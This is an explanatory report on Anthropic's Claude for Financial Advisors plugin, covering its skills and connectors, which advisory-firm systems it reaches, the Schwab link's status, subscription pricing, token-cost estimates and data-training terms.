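# Claude for Financial Advisors: what Anthropic launched in September 2026 and how an advisory firm can use and judge it

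## What Anthropic launched and which work it is meant to take over

Claude for Financial Advisors is an add-on to Claude, Anthropic's AI model. It connects Claude to the software in which American financial advisers keep their client records, and includes written procedures for routine jobs such as preparing for a client meeting or checking an advertisement against the rules. Anthropic launched it on 14 September 2026 at the Future Proof Festival, a wealth management conference in Huntington Beach, California. Rogers (2026), in *Anthropic’s 'big deal' Claude for Financial Advisors feels the love*, said it generated the most buzz on the festival's first day.

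The package contains eight procedures, which Anthropic calls skills, and eleven links to outside programs, which it calls connectors. Both numbers come from Anthropic's announcement, which Blanco (2026) summarised in Spanish on the day of the launch in *Anthropic lanza Claude para asesores financieros*. Salinger (2026), in *Claude has entered the chat. Will tens of thousands of RIAs reply?*, counted more than a dozen industry collaborators that joined Anthropic at the festival, including Charles Schwab, BlackRock and Vanguard.

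### The firms and the software they already use

The typical user works at a registered investment adviser (RIA), a US firm registered to give investment advice for a fee. An RIA owes its clients a fiduciary duty, so it must act in their best interest and disclose its conflicts of interest. According to Blanco, Anthropic also intends the product for wealth management teams at other kinds of firm, but not for savers who want to chat about their own money.

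A custodian such as Charles Schwab, rather than the RIA itself, normally holds clients' cash and securities and keeps the official record of each account. The adviser has permission to view the accounts and usually to trade in them. Most firms also use several other kinds of software. A portfolio platform such as Orion or Addepar gathers the accounts and calculates their performance. Planning software such as MoneyGuide projects whether a client's savings will last through retirement. Client relationship management (CRM) software such as Wealthbox stores contacts, notes and tasks, and many advisers now also use a program such as Zocks to take notes during meetings.

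Advisers organise their work by household, meaning the people and accounts they treat as one client. A married couple with a joint brokerage account, two retirement accounts and a trust for a grandchild might be one household in the CRM, four accounts at the custodian and a single plan in the planning software. Before the couple's annual review, somebody has to log into each system and copy what is needed into a document, which people in the trade call the "swivel chair" problem. Ben Henry-Moreland and Michael Kitces, writing in InvestmentNews' *Anthropic debuts Claude For Advisors to augment, not supplant, existing advisor tech* (2026), see this as the problem the plugin is meant to solve. Anthropic is not, at least for now, trying to replace any of the programs.

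### Where an adviser's week goes

Anthropic's case for the product relies on a figure from Kitces Research, the survey arm of Michael Kitces's education business for financial planners, that a typical advisory practice spends only about one sixth of its time in meetings with clients. Blanco repeats the figure from the announcement without a year or a sample size, so it is better treated as a rough proportion than as a baseline for measuring a firm's own savings. The figure also covers the whole practice, so if some employees rarely meet clients, the advisers themselves spend more than a sixth of their time in meetings.

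Kitces also found that advisers without an AI notetaker spend an average of one hour preparing for each client meeting and another hour following up, which is work that software might help with. If meetings take up one sixth of a 40-hour week, an adviser has six or seven a week, assuming each lasts an hour, though lengths vary a good deal. Those meetings require about 13 hours of preparation and follow-up. Meetings and the work around them would then fill about half the week, leaving the other half for financial plans, investment decisions, client requests, and running the business.

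The 13 hours are the most obvious target for a tool like this one, though a firm that already has a notetaker has presumably saved part of them. The other half of the week is harder to judge. Rogers reported that Shirl Penney, whose company Dynasty Financial Partners took part in the launch, said more than 80% of an adviser's week goes on middle- and back-office work. That number seems to come from subtracting Kitces's figure for time in meetings from the whole week, which leaves five sixths, or 83%. But the time outside meetings also includes work such as figuring out whether a client can afford to retire at 60, which is a large part of what the client pays for. Kitces makes the more modest claim that advisers spend a lot of time on administration outside meetings.

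Anthropic's announcement cites the Employee Benefit Research Institute's 2026 Retirement Confidence Survey, which found that more than four in ten US workers do not know whom to turn to for financial or retirement advice. Anthropic reasons that advisers who spend fewer hours on preparation could take on new clients. Firms could instead use the time to see their current clients more often, or they could employ fewer assistants.

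### From a typed request to a draft

Claude is a large language model, a program that is trained on a very large body of text and writes replies to the text it is given. By itself it has no information about any particular household. The September release gives it a way to fetch that information and instructions for using it.

InvestmentNews gives the example of a meeting brief. Today an adviser might open Tamarac, a portfolio platform, for investment performance, MoneyGuide for the latest planning projections, and Zocks for notes from the last annual review, then format it all as an agenda in Word. With the plugin, the adviser types "run /pre-meeting" and the client's name. Separate agents, each a run of the model with one part of the job, connect to the three systems and prepare their parts of the agenda. Claude combines these into a draft, which the adviser reads and corrects before taking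 it into the meeting.

That one line of typing relies on several components, including connectors, which are links that let Claude read, and sometimes change, data in another program. The connectors all follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic published in 2024. Under MCP, the supplier of a program runs a small service that lists the available operations, such as fetching an account's balances or adding a note to a contact, and the details each one needs. Claude picks an operation and sends a request in the standard form, and the service returns the data if the user has permission to see it. Because the form is standard, the supplier can write this service once for every AI model that supports MCP, instead of building a custom link for each model.

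A skill is a packaged set of instructions that Claude follows for one kind of work. The skill behind "/pre-meeting" covers what to look up and how to set out the result. According to Anthropic's documentation for its finance plugins, Claude applies a skill by itself when a request seems to call for it, or the user types a slash and chooses the skill by name. Betterment's *Anthropic's new plugin changes how advisors should think about AI* describes the skills in Anthropic's earlier finance templates as files in Markdown, a simple text format, which anyone can download free from the code-sharing site GitHub and edit. (Betterment sells its own services to advisers, so it has an interest in how they see Anthropic.) Anthropic has also put the adviser product's feature set on GitHub, so a firm's compliance officer can read Claude's instructions before anyone uses them, which is seldom possible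 with commercial software.

Claude for Financial Advisors is a plugin, a single install that bundles skills with the connectors they need. It runs in Claude Cowork, Anthropic's program for handing office tasks to Claude.

Anthropic meters and bills the use of its models in tokens, units of text that are each roughly a short word or part of one. A request to prepare for a meeting is only a few words long, but the token count also includes the skill's instructions, the records that come back from each system, and the draft Claude writes. This is why InvestmentNews expects work across several systems to use far more tokens than ordinary questions do, which would affect a firm's bill.

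A language model produces text by probability, so it can carry out the same written instruction slightly differently each time, unlike a spreadsheet formula. It can also make mistakes in arithmetic. Henry-Moreland and Kitces point out that software companies serving advisers often build conventional calculators into their AI products because they do not fully trust the model with the sums. In a meeting brief, a figure Claude has calculated may look identical to one it has copied from Tamarac, but the calculated figure deserves a closer check.

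### The finance products that came before

By September 2026, Anthropic had been selling to the financial industry for more than a year, but mostly to people who weren't financial advisors. It launched *Claude for Financial Services* in July 2025 for analysts and fund managers, who study companies and securities and seldom meet a household. Jonathan Pelosi, Anthropic's global head of industry for financial services, told Banking Dive that it would speed up work these people already did, such as due diligence, financial modelling and pitch decks. It used market and company data from suppliers including FactSet, PitchBook and S&P Global. One customer Anthropic put forward was Bridgewater, the hedge fund company, whose AIA Labs had been building tools on Claude since 2023, including an assistant that wrote code and drew charts for its investment analysts. In October 2025, Anthropic announced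 an expansion in *Advancing Claude for Financial Services*, adding a version of Claude that works inside Excel, more connectors and the first skills for finance, which it offered as a preview to subscribers on some of its paid plans.

Anthropic began targeting financial advisers in early 2026. On 24 February it released plugins for Cowork that covered human resources, investment banking and design, and it let business customers adapt them, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Links AI Agent With Tools for Investment Banking, HR* (2026). The wealth management plugins described in The Daily Upside's *Anthropic Bets Big on Wealth Management with New AI Tools* appear to belong to the same release. They allowed advisory firms to build private programs on Anthropic's technology. Two large companies in the adviser market adopted them, LPL, which has more than 30,000 advisers in its network, and Orion.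 Orion's president of technology, Reed Colley, said they would speed up jobs including meeting preparation, client reviews, proposals, plan reviews and even rebalancing, according to InvestmentNews' *LPL, Orion add Anthropic's new AI for advisors*.

In May 2026 Anthropic followed with ten agent templates, ready-made combinations of skills, connectors and subagents (separate runs of the model that each handle part of a task). InvestmentNews' *Anthropic rolls out financial services agents* lists several, including a pitch builder, a reviewer of company earnings, a general ledger reconciler, and a tool that screens new customers' identity files for the compliance team. A firm could run a template as a plugin on an analyst's desktop or, for longer jobs, on Anthropic's own platform. Anthropic's guide for finance firms gives the example of an agent that spends several hours on a month-end reconciliation.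 Anthropic also released new connectors at the same time. Its *Agents for financial services* names Dun & Bradstreet, which verifies the identity of businesses, and Fiscal AI, which supplies data on listed companies. The ten templates included a meeting preparation tool, but the list as a whole seems to describe work done at a bank. InvestmentNews' *As Anthropic deepens its push into finance, RIA execs draw lines* (2026) likewise placed most of this work at banks and similar institutions.

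OpenAI was competing for the same customers. It released a set of tools for financial work alongside its GPT-5.5 model in spring 2026, as Axios' *Anthropic deepens its ties to Wall Street* (2026) reported. In September, days before Anthropic's launch at Future Proof, it released a finance version of ChatGPT for bankers and analysts.

### What the September release added

The new element in September was access to the client's own records. The earlier connectors mostly supplied facts about markets and companies, which are the same for every user. The new ones connect to the programs that show what a particular household owns, what it plans to do and what it said at the last meeting. Claude already had links to general office and data services, including Microsoft 365, Salesforce, DocuSign and Morningstar.

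The skills also follow the adviser's routine. Besides the meeting brief, Anthropic advertises workflows for follow-ups, CRM updates and compliance checks, which it calls "ready-made" in Professional Adviser's *Anthropic rolls out Claude for US financial advisers* (2026). One skill compares a client's portfolio with its target mix of assets and reports the gap, known as drift. Another checks marketing material against the Securities and Exchange Commission's Marketing Rule, which governs what investment advisers may say in advertisements. A third prepares a briefing on a client's estate and taxes.

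Blanco and InvestmentNews each list eleven connectors, but they count them differently. Blanco includes Charles Schwab and counts Envestnet, which owns both Tamarac and MoneyGuide, once. InvestmentNews counts Tamarac and MoneyGuide separately and leaves Schwab out because its link was not yet live on 9 November, eight weeks after the launch. Schwab was the only custodian among the launch partners, so during those weeks the plugin could not connect directly to a custodian's official account records, and an adviser who wanted balances had to get them through a portfolio platform. *Anthropic extends reach into advisory industry with slew of new partners* (Rogers, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced a further group of partners on 27 October.

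The release also changed Anthropic's position in the market. Many AI products for advisers, including Hazel, Slant and Jump, have no model of their own. They send requests to Anthropic or OpenAI and add an interface, prepared instructions and links to the firm's data. Orion planned to use the February plugins in a similar way, with Claude's skills working inside its Denali AI platform. With the September release, the adviser works in Claude instead, and Claude fetches data from Orion and other sources.

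### Where investment advice begins

Anthropic intends Claude to prepare the material and the professional to decide what to recommend. *Anthropic has built a Claude tool for financial advisers* (Constantin, 2026) reported on launch day that Anthropic says Claude will not "explicitly" give investment advice, and objected to the word "explicitly". In the European Union, a recommendation can count as regulated advice when a firm presents it as suitable for the client, and the European Securities and Markets Authority, the EU's markets regulator, holds that a firm can do this implicitly.

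The plugin is for the US market, where European rules do not apply, but the same practical difficulty arises there. If Claude reviews a household's accounts and reports that shares make up 72% of the portfolio against a target of 60%, it is reporting a measurement. If it then adds "discuss reducing US shares" to the draft agenda for the next meeting, it has come close to a recommendation, even though nobody asked for one and the adviser can delete the item. How meaningful the distinction between preparing for a meeting and giving advice is depends on whether the adviser actually weighs that item before the client sees it. In the US, the firm keeps the fiduciary duty regardless of who or what wrote the first draft.

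*Introducing Personal Finance in Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) announced a consumer feature on 5 November 2026 that is not part of the adviser plugin. It lets people connect their own accounts and ask Claude about their money directly, without an adviser. The two products have similar names and appeared within eight weeks of each other.

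## Checking whether the tool reaches a firm's own systems

Before paying for Claude for Financial Advisors, a firm can list the programs it uses and check whether each one has a connector. Blanco warned on launch day that a firm whose custodian or CRM has no connector would lose much of the benefit. The loss depends on which program lacks a connector and whether a connected program holds the same information.

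### The launch connectors

Eleven companies supplied connectors or promised them at the launch. They account for twelve programs, since Tamarac and MoneyGuide both belong to Envestnet.

The table shows what each program supplies and whether Claude can change anything in it or only read it. For the six programs marked with an asterisk, the table gives the kind of information the program holds, and a firm should ask the supplier how much of that the connector passes on.

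| Program | What it supplies | Can Claude also write to it? |
|---|---|---|
| Addepar | Portfolio data and analysis, covering public and private markets | Unconfirmed |
| BlackRock (Advisor Center) | Model portfolios (ready-made mixes of funds) and tools for building portfolios | Unconfirmed |
| Charles Schwab | Balances, positions, transactions, cost basis, alerts and the status of money movements | No (link not live on 9 November) |
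| Envestnet Tamarac | Accounts and households | Unconfirmed |
| Envestnet MoneyGuide | A snapshot of the client's financial plan | Unconfirmed |
| iCapital* | Information on alternative investments, such as private funds | Unconfirmed |
| Orion* | Accounts, holdings and performance | Unconfirmed |
| SS&C Black Diamond* | Accounts, holdings and performance | Unconfirmed |
| Vanguard* | Information on Vanguard's funds and portfolios | Unconfirmed |
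| Wealthbox* | Contacts, notes and tasks | Probably |
| Wealth.com* | Estate and tax planning records | Unconfirmed |
| Zocks | Notes and client details from recorded meetings | No |

Only two entries in the last column are firm. Schwab's head of AI for advisers told Cohen (2026, *Schwab offers $4,800 credit to cover Claude enterprise seat cost for RIAs*) that Schwab's link is read-only, and *Zocks debuts Claude plugin with seven skills for financial advisors* (Almazora, 2026) reports the same of Zocks. Some other connectors presumably accept changes, since Henry-Moreland and Kitces say the plugin is meant to move data "in and out" of an adviser's tools, but they don't say which ones. Wealthbox is the most likely, because it is the only CRM among the launch partners and, according to Professional Adviser, Anthropic advertises CRM updates. But the advertisement might refer to Salesforce, which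 many larger firms use as their CRM and which Claude could already connect to.

The difference matters when Claude makes a mistake. If it misreads a balance, the error appears in a draft, where the adviser has a chance to catch it. If it writes a wrong note into the CRM, the error becomes part of the firm's records, and Claude may read it back as a fact when it prepares the next meeting. A firm should therefore get a written answer from each supplier about which records Claude can change. (An administrator may be able to restrict this further, depending on the subscription.)

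A connector also rarely offers everything its program can do, because the supplier decides which operations to make available. For example, a snapshot of a couple's MoneyGuide plan should let Claude report whether their savings are likely to last. If they then ask about retiring two years earlier, someone may still have to run the new projection in MoneyGuide.

A firm can also use Claude's older connectors for office work and market data. Blanco's list of these includes Microsoft 365, Salesforce and the file storage service Box. Microsoft 365 is probably the most useful for most advisers, since it holds the firm's email, calendar and documents. In May 2026 Anthropic added several more specialised sources, including IBISWorld for industry financials, Third Bridge for interviews with industry experts and Verisk for insurance data, according to InvestmentNews. An analyst might use these every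 day, but they are of little use for a household's annual review.

Moody's released an MCP app with its credit ratings and data on more than 600 million companies, rather than a connector. Anthropic says a connector gives Claude access to a supplier's data, while an MCP app puts the supplier's own tools inside Claude.

### Whether the Schwab link works

Schwab's link would affect more firms than most of the others because nearly 17,000 RIAs keep client assets there, by Cohen's count. Reports from the autumn conflict on whether the link is running.

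The Professions Cloud's *Schwab Brings Claude and Ester to RIAs* (2026), a software guide dated 31 October, says Schwab is adding Claude for Financial Advisors to Schwab Advisor Center, the website advisers use to work with their Schwab accounts. It says Schwab is also adding Ester, Wealth.com's AI tool for estate and tax planning. Nine days later, Henry-Moreland and Kitces wrote that the Claude connection was not yet live.

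The later report is very likely the right one. Schwab's (2026) November list of new technology for advisers includes Ester, which is free to all advisers on the site, and doesn't mention Claude. Schwab's *What's New* (2026), a separate November update on outside software, reports three new suppliers starting development projects and seven launching pilots with users. It doesn't name them, so Claude could be in either group, but neither a development project nor a pilot is a general release.

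The confusion is understandable because Ester was available and Schwab was already offering firms a credit towards a Claude subscription. At Schwab's IMPACT conference in late October, Alison Dooher, head of AI for Schwab Advisor Services, also talked about the Claude link in the present tense.

As of 9 November, the latest date with a clear report, Schwab had announced the link and decided its limits but had not switched it on. A firm that uses Schwab can look for Claude in Schwab's integration matrix, a table of outside programs that marks recent changes with gold stars.

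Dooher told Cohen that Claude will be able to view and analyse client and account information but not place trades or move money, and that Schwab will mask account numbers and withhold social security numbers. He said Schwab was "starting with" read-only access, so it may allow more later. The masking protects clients, but it could make it harder to match records between systems. If a client has two similar retirement accounts, Claude may have to tell them apart by name or balance, depending on how much of each number Schwab hides.

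Two other connections are easy to mistake for this one. EconoTimes' *Schwab Tests Trader AI Access While Barring Model From Moving Money* (2026) reports that in October Schwab began a limited pilot that lets traders link one AI model to its systems. That pilot isn't part of the adviser plugin. The other connection is Zocks' own link to Schwab. According to the Zocks entry in Schwab's product catalogue, an adviser can use it to bring live balances, positions, transactions and cost basis into Zocks when preparing for a meeting. This could make up for the missing connector only if the Zocks connector then passes the data to Claude, which a firm would need to check with Zocks.

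A firm also shouldn't expect to fill the gap by giving an AI agent a password. Schwab is blocking agents that try to log in to accounts on clients' behalf, according to *Schwab CEO says firm is blocking rogue AI agents from client accounts* (Cohen, 2026). An agent using an adviser's own login is a different case, but a firm would be unwise to rely on Schwab being more lenient with it.

### What suppliers have added since the launch

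Rogers lists five more companies that announced connectors on 27 October, the opening day of Schwab's conference: Invesco, FINNY, CAIS, Conquest and 55ip. Invesco is a fund manager, and FINNY helps advisers find prospective clients. CAIS deals in alternative investments. Its connector lets advisers query fund data and assess managers' performance, according to InvestmentNews' *Rockefeller taps Anthropic's Claude to build AI-enabled wealth management platform*. Conquest makes financial planning software, which gives Claude a second planning tool alongside MoneyGuide. 55ip, a J.P. Morgan Asset Management subsidiary, connected its technology for moving portfolios with less tax.

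Michael Camp, 55ip's chief client officer, said the company's technology was already available through the new connector. For the other four, a firm should check that the connector works before relying on it.

Jump already had a connector. On the same day, it announced skills for Claude that turn the decisions and promises made in a client conversation into next steps.

Zocks had already released its own plugin, on 30 September. Firms install it separately from Anthropic's. Its seven skills are all based on Zocks's records of past client meetings. Almazora describes one that searches recent conversations for held-away assets, meaning client money the adviser does not manage, such as a former employer's pension plan. The skill ranks these assets and shows where any discussion of moving them stalled. Another lists clients who have fallen out of touch, with a reason to call and a suggested opening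 line for each. Others prepare material for a household review, look for tax savings, or work out who makes a household's financial decisions. One picks the most valuable opportunity for a household and shows three runners-up.

The plugin works through the Zocks connector, so Claude can see only the Zocks data the adviser allows, and it loses that access when the adviser disconnects. Claude can't change anything in Zocks.

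All seven skills depend on what people have said in recorded meetings. If a client has a large pension with a former employer but has never mentioned it on a recording, the search won't find it. A firm that started using Zocks last spring will get much less from the skills than one with years of recordings. If the firm runs both plugins, either one can prepare material for a client review. Anthropic's meeting brief can combine portfolio data, the financial plan and meeting notes, while the Zocks version starts from conversations, so an adviser who asks for "a review for the Garcias" should check which skill Claude used.

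### Widely used programs with no connector

The launch connectors don't cover several of the best-known systems in the business: the custodians Fidelity and Pershing, the planning tools eMoney and RightCapital, and the CRM Redtail. None of these was among the October partners either. Orion owns Redtail, but a connector to Orion's portfolio data doesn't necessarily reach the notes and tasks in Redtail.

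A supplier can also publish a connector without joining Anthropic's launch. Zocks had one in April 2026, five months before the plugin appeared, and it worked with ChatGPT as well as Claude. A firm should therefore check the current connector directory in Claude and then ask the supplier, which may be testing a connector it hasn't advertised.

Some of these gaps matter more than others. A firm that keeps its clients' money at Fidelity probably also has a portfolio platform, such as Orion or Black Diamond, which usually collects balances and transactions from the custodian overnight. Claude can read that data from the platform. It would miss same-day transactions and the status of transfers, which matter when a client calls to ask where a payment is but make little difference to an annual review.

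A missing planning tool is harder to work around, because usually no other program holds an up-to-date projection of whether the client's savings will last. Without the CRM, Claude can't read the notes and open tasks before a meeting or file anything afterwards. Blanco singles out the custodian and the CRM as the links to check, but for meeting preparation the planning tool probably matters more than the custodian.

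### One firm's seven systems

Suppose a firm with six advisers uses the programs below. The firm is invented, but the combination is an ordinary one.

| System | What the firm uses it for | Connector on 9 November |
|---|---|---|
| Charles Schwab | Custodian | Announced, not live |
| Orion | Portfolio platform | Yes |
| RightCapital | Financial planning | None in the launch set |
| Redtail | CRM | None in the launch set |
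| Zocks | Meeting notes | Yes, read-only |
| Wealth.com | Estate planning | Yes |
| Microsoft 365 | Email, calendar and documents | Yes, a general connector |

Four of the seven systems have a connector, but that count is a poor guide to how much the firm would benefit, because each workflow needs a different combination of systems.

Three jobs should run fully. Checking an advertisement against the Marketing Rule needs only the advertisement's text and Claude's instructions. Measuring drift needs the client's holdings and target mix, and Orion can supply both if the firm keeps its targets there. If the targets are in a spreadsheet on someone's laptop, this job runs only partly. Claude can also draft a follow-up email from the Zocks notes for the adviser to correct and send.

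Claude can prepare only part of the meeting brief. It can take performance from Orion, the last conversation from Zocks and recent emails from Microsoft 365. It can't access the retirement projection in RightCapital or the open tasks in Redtail, so an assistant has to look those up and add them. Claude can also prepare only part of the estate and tax briefing, using estate records from Wealth.com and holdings from Orion, but without any income projections the firm has built in RightCapital.

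Claude can't complete two jobs. It can write a note for the CRM, but somebody has to paste it into Redtail. The firm may not need Claude for this, as Zocks advertises that it sends meeting data straight to a firm's CRM. Claude also can't report whether a client's transfer has gone through, because that information is at Schwab.

For this firm, the plugin would do part of the meeting preparation and reduce the number of programs the assistant has to open from five or six to two. That may well be worth having, but it's much less than in the demonstration, where one typed line produces the whole agenda. If the firm used MoneyGuide and Wealthbox instead of RightCapital and Redtail, the brief could draw on every system it needs. Few firms should change their planning software or CRM for that reason alone, since moving years of client records would probably take more time than the brief saves.

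### How a missing source looks in a draft

A human assistant who can't get into RightCapital will tell the adviser. A missing source can be much harder to notice when Claude writes the brief, because it works from whatever the connectors return, and a brief based on four sources can read as smoothly as one based on six.

Suppose an adviser tells a couple at a March review that they are on track to retire at 62, and Zocks records the remark. In August the couple buy a second home, a colleague updates their plan in RightCapital, and the projection now shows their money running out when they are 84. Before the next meeting, Claude searches the systems it can reach, finds the March remark and writes that the couple are on track to retire at 62. The statement comes from a real record, and nothing in the draft looks wrong. The adviser also gets no error message, because Claude has no link to RightCapital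 and therefore made no request that could fail.

If a connector exists but doesn't work because a login has expired or the adviser lacks permission to see an account, the supplier's service will normally return an error. Claude can then mention the error in the draft, but it may instead leave the section out. Neither Anthropic nor outside reviewers appear to have measured how often the plugin warns an adviser about a missing source.

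A firm can make such gaps easier to spot by editing the skill so that every brief ends with a list of the systems Claude used, the date of the information from each, and the systems it could not reach. The instructions should name the missing programs, so that the brief for this firm always includes the line "Retirement projection: check RightCapital". Claude writes this list too, so it can also contain mistakes.

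A more reliable check is to choose a household the adviser knows well and find one fact that exists only in each system, such as an open task in Redtail or the latest projection in RightCapital. The adviser asks Claude for each fact. A correct answer from Orion or Zocks shows the link works for that household. If Claude gives a retirement projection for a client whose plan is in RightCapital, the adviser knows it came from somewhere else, perhaps an old email, and that the same thing could happen in a real brief. The firm should repeat the check whenever it changes a program or a supplier updates its connector.

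## Choosing a subscription: price, data terms and access

A firm pays for Claude for Financial Advisors through its Claude subscription, and Anthropic's published prices include no separate charge for the plugin. Most firms will choose between two business plans, Team and Enterprise. The plan determines the price, whether Anthropic can train its models on what staff type, and whether the firm can later look up who asked Claude for a client's records.

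### The plans that can run the plugin

In late November 2026, Anthropic's plan comparison listed skills and connectors on every plan, including the free one. Giving Claude a longer task to finish by itself, such as a meeting brief, requires a paid plan. Any paid plan should therefore be able to run the plugin. Pro, Max and Ultra are for individuals, while Team and Enterprise are for organisations and let an administrator manage everyone's account.

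| | Pro | Max | Team | Enterprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly price per person, paid yearly | $17 | Not offered | $20 standard, $100 premium | $20, with at least 20 seats |
| Monthly price per person, paid monthly | $20 | From $100 | $25 standard, $125 premium | Not offered |
| Use of the models | Included, up to a limit | Included, up to a higher limit | Included, up to a limit (higher for premium seats) | Extra, at the rates Anthropic charges software developers |
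| Does Anthropic train on the data? | Unless the user opts out | Unless the user opts out | Not by default | Not by default |
| Can an administrator control connectors and spending? | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Different permissions for different roles | No | No | No | Yes |
| Audit logs | No | No | No | Yes |
| Can the firm set how long data is kept? | No | No | No | Yes |

Most of the dollar figures come from *Claude · Anthropic*, the price-tracking site ChangeRadar's 22 August copy of Anthropic's pricing page. Cohen reported the same yearly seat price for Team and Enterprise in late October. Anthropic has since added Ultra, which has higher limits than Max and the same data terms.

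An audit log records who did what in the firm's Claude account. Suppose a client complains that details of her divorce have reached her brother, who is also a client. On Enterprise, the compliance officer can start with the log, whereas on Team the officer would have to ask each adviser.

The lack of role-based permissions on Team is easier to work around. A Team administrator can control which connectors the firm uses, but apparently can't allow one for advisers and block it for interns. A connector returns only what the user has permission to see, so the firm can restrict interns' logins in Orion or Wealthbox instead.

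The plans also differ in which models they include. Anthropic sells four model families, from Haiku, the cheapest, through Sonnet and Opus to Fable, the most capable. Team users need a premium seat to use Fable under their normal allowance. An advisor may not need Fable for a meeting brief that mostly copies figures and summarises notes.

### Installing the plugin after the Cowork merger

At launch, the plugin ran in Cowork, which was separate from Claude's ordinary chat. Two days later, on 16 September, Anthropic merged the two into one assistant, so users no longer have to choose between them for each task. Pro and Max subscribers were to get the change first, followed by Team and Free users (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic merges its chat and agentic products into one AI assistant*).

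Older installation guides may therefore not match what an adviser sees on screen. In Anthropic's instructions for its earlier finance plugins, the user opens the Cowork tab in the desktop app, chooses "Customize" and "Browse plugins", and pastes in the collection's GitHub address. In the merged product, the user should no longer need to open the Cowork tab. By November, Henry-Moreland and Kitces were writing in InvestmentNews that the adviser plugin runs directly from Claude's chat box. A firm can also look in the Claude Marketplace, a catalogue that opened on 23 September with more than 2,000 connectors, according to Cross (2026), in *Claude Sonnet Price Cut by a Third, Context Hits 1M Tokens*.

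Under those older instructions, each person installs the plugins themselves. It's better for an administrator to distribute one copy of the skills to the whole firm, which Team and Enterprise allow and the personal plans don't. Otherwise, if the compliance officer wants the meeting brief to list the systems Claude couldn't reach, every adviser has to make the same edit, and somebody will probably forget.

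### Two published prices

*Anthropic’s Enterprise plan urged for advisors in Claude roll-out* (Cohen, 2026) gave the Enterprise price as $20, which is the fee for a seat before any usage. Blanco's higher figure of $70 to $120 per user per month is Anthropic's estimate of what a user will typically spend.

Aaron Steinberg, who runs ThrivAI, an AI consulting firm for RIAs, applied the estimate to a firm with ten advisers and got $8,400 to $14,400 a year. Enterprise has a minimum of 20 seats, so a firm that size would have to pay $4,800 a year in seat fees before any usage.

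It isn't clear whether Anthropic's estimate includes the $20 seat. If it does, the ten advisers would use $6,000 to $12,000 worth of tokens a year, and their annual Enterprise bill would be $10,800 to $16,800. If the estimate covers only tokens, the bill would be $13,200 to $19,200. Either way, $2,400 of the bill pays for unused seats.

Geoff Moore, chief information officer of Valmark Financial Group, wrote on LinkedIn that Anthropic's guidance of $75 to $120 a month seemed reasonable based on the use he had seen among advisers, but that some were paying more than $300, Cohen reported. At $300 a month each, ten advisers would cost a firm $36,000 a year. Moore's figure is one of the few published that come from a firm using Claude rather than from Anthropic or a consultant's calculations.

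The Team price includes some usage. Ten standard seats cost $2,400 a year and ten premium seats cost $12,000. Anthropic doesn't state the limits in tokens, and says how fast a user reaches them depends on the model, the length of the chats and the size of the files. When an adviser reaches the limit, the firm can buy more usage or the adviser can wait. A firm can therefore cap its Team bill more easily than its Enterprise bill, but it can't tell in advance how many meeting briefs a standard seat will cover.

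Most AI software made specifically for advisers has a flat monthly fee. The supplier still pays Anthropic or OpenAI by the token, so light users effectively subsidise heavy ones, as Henry-Moreland and Kitces explain in InvestmentNews. A firm that switches from such software to Claude on Enterprise loses that subsidy if its advisers are heavy users and saves money if they are light ones.

### Why usage is hard to predict

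Anthropic charges more for the tokens Claude writes than for those it reads. Sonnet 5.5, released on 28 September, costs $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written.

This example is invented but uses real prices. Ten advisers hold a total of 2,000 client meetings a year. For each meeting, Claude reads 200,000 tokens of records and instructions and writes a brief of 5,000 tokens. The reading costs 40 cents per brief and the writing costs 5 cents, so a year's briefs cost $900.

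That total assumes Claude reads everything once, but an agent works in steps, and the model has no memory between them. After each request to Orion or Zocks, the software sends the model what it has gathered so far along with the new result. If it sends the full 200,000 tokens ten times, Claude reads two million tokens for each brief, and the year's total rises to $8,100, even though the finished briefs are no longer than before.

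Anthropic offers a discount, called prompt caching, for this kind of repetition. Storing the text for five minutes costs a quarter more than an ordinary reading. While it is stored, each reading by Sonnet 5.5 costs $0.10 per million tokens, a twentieth of the normal price. If nine of the ten readings qualify for the discount, the year's briefs cost about $1,460.

| 2,000 invented briefs a year | Sonnet 5.5 ($2 and $10) | Sonnet 4.6 ($3 and $15) | Fable 5.1 ($10 and $50) |
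|---|---|---|---|
| Claude reads the material once | $900 | $1,350 | $4,500 |
| Claude reads it ten times, no discount | $8,100 | $12,150 | $40,500 |
| Claude reads it ten times, with caching | $1,460 | $2,730 | $6,400 |

The prices for the two older models come from *Anthropic API pricing in 2026*, a guide by the software company eesel. Some guides may still quote $3 and $15 for newer Sonnet models too, because Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5* (2026) announced an increase to those prices after August, which Anthropic later cancelled. Judging by its caching price, Fable 5.2, the current version, costs about a fifth less than Fable 5.1 for reading text.

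A firm can't count on the caching discount. It applies only when the repeated text comes at the start of the request and the next reading follows within five minutes, although each reading restarts the clock. An adviser who takes a phone call while Claude is waiting for approval may lose it. (Anthropic also offers an hour's storage, at twice the normal reading price.)

For Sonnet 5.5, the first two rows come to $7.50 and $67.50 per adviser per month. The second figure is close to the low end of Anthropic's estimate, even though it covers only one of the plugin's eight skills. The example also assumes only about four meetings a week per adviser. At the six or seven that Kitces's figures imply, the cost would be about 50% higher.

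Nolan cites a Stanford Digital Economy Lab study in which coding agents used roughly 1,000 times as many tokens as simple chat tasks. That ratio probably doesn't apply to meeting preparation, which is very different from writing software. But Nolan warns that the merged assistant could send simple questions through the same multi-step process, making those more expensive too. Anthropic's rate card for developers also adds 10% when processing must take place in the United States and doubles the price for the faster mode of Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2.

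Administrators on both business plans can limit spending, and a low limit for the first month would keep one badly written skill from using up the year's budget. Enterprise administrators can also give each team a single shared budget, a feature Anthropic introduced on 28 October in *Smart reports, surveys, and pooled group budgets for Claude Enterprise* (2026). Since 6 November, eligible Enterprise customers have been able to tag projects with their own codes and see most of the spending under each tag, according to Anthropic's *Release notes*. A firm that kept meeting briefs and drift reports in separate projects could see within a month which costs more.

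### What Anthropic can do with client data

Anthropic can train its models on conversations from the personal plans unless the user opts out, but by default it doesn't train on those from Team and Enterprise. A firm whose advisers use Pro relies on each of them to have opted out, and it has no central account from which to check. This is why Henry-Moreland and Kitces consider a business plan virtually a requirement for a firm that handles client data, even apart from its legal duties to protect that data.

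*Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* contains Anthropic's broadest promise, that it has never trained on enterprise data without explicit permission and never will. The promise doesn't extend to personal plans. Anthropic's own comparison gives Team the same default protection from training as Enterprise, but news reports have sometimes described the coverage differently. Cohen, for example, wrote that Anthropic normally offers this protection only on enterprise plans.

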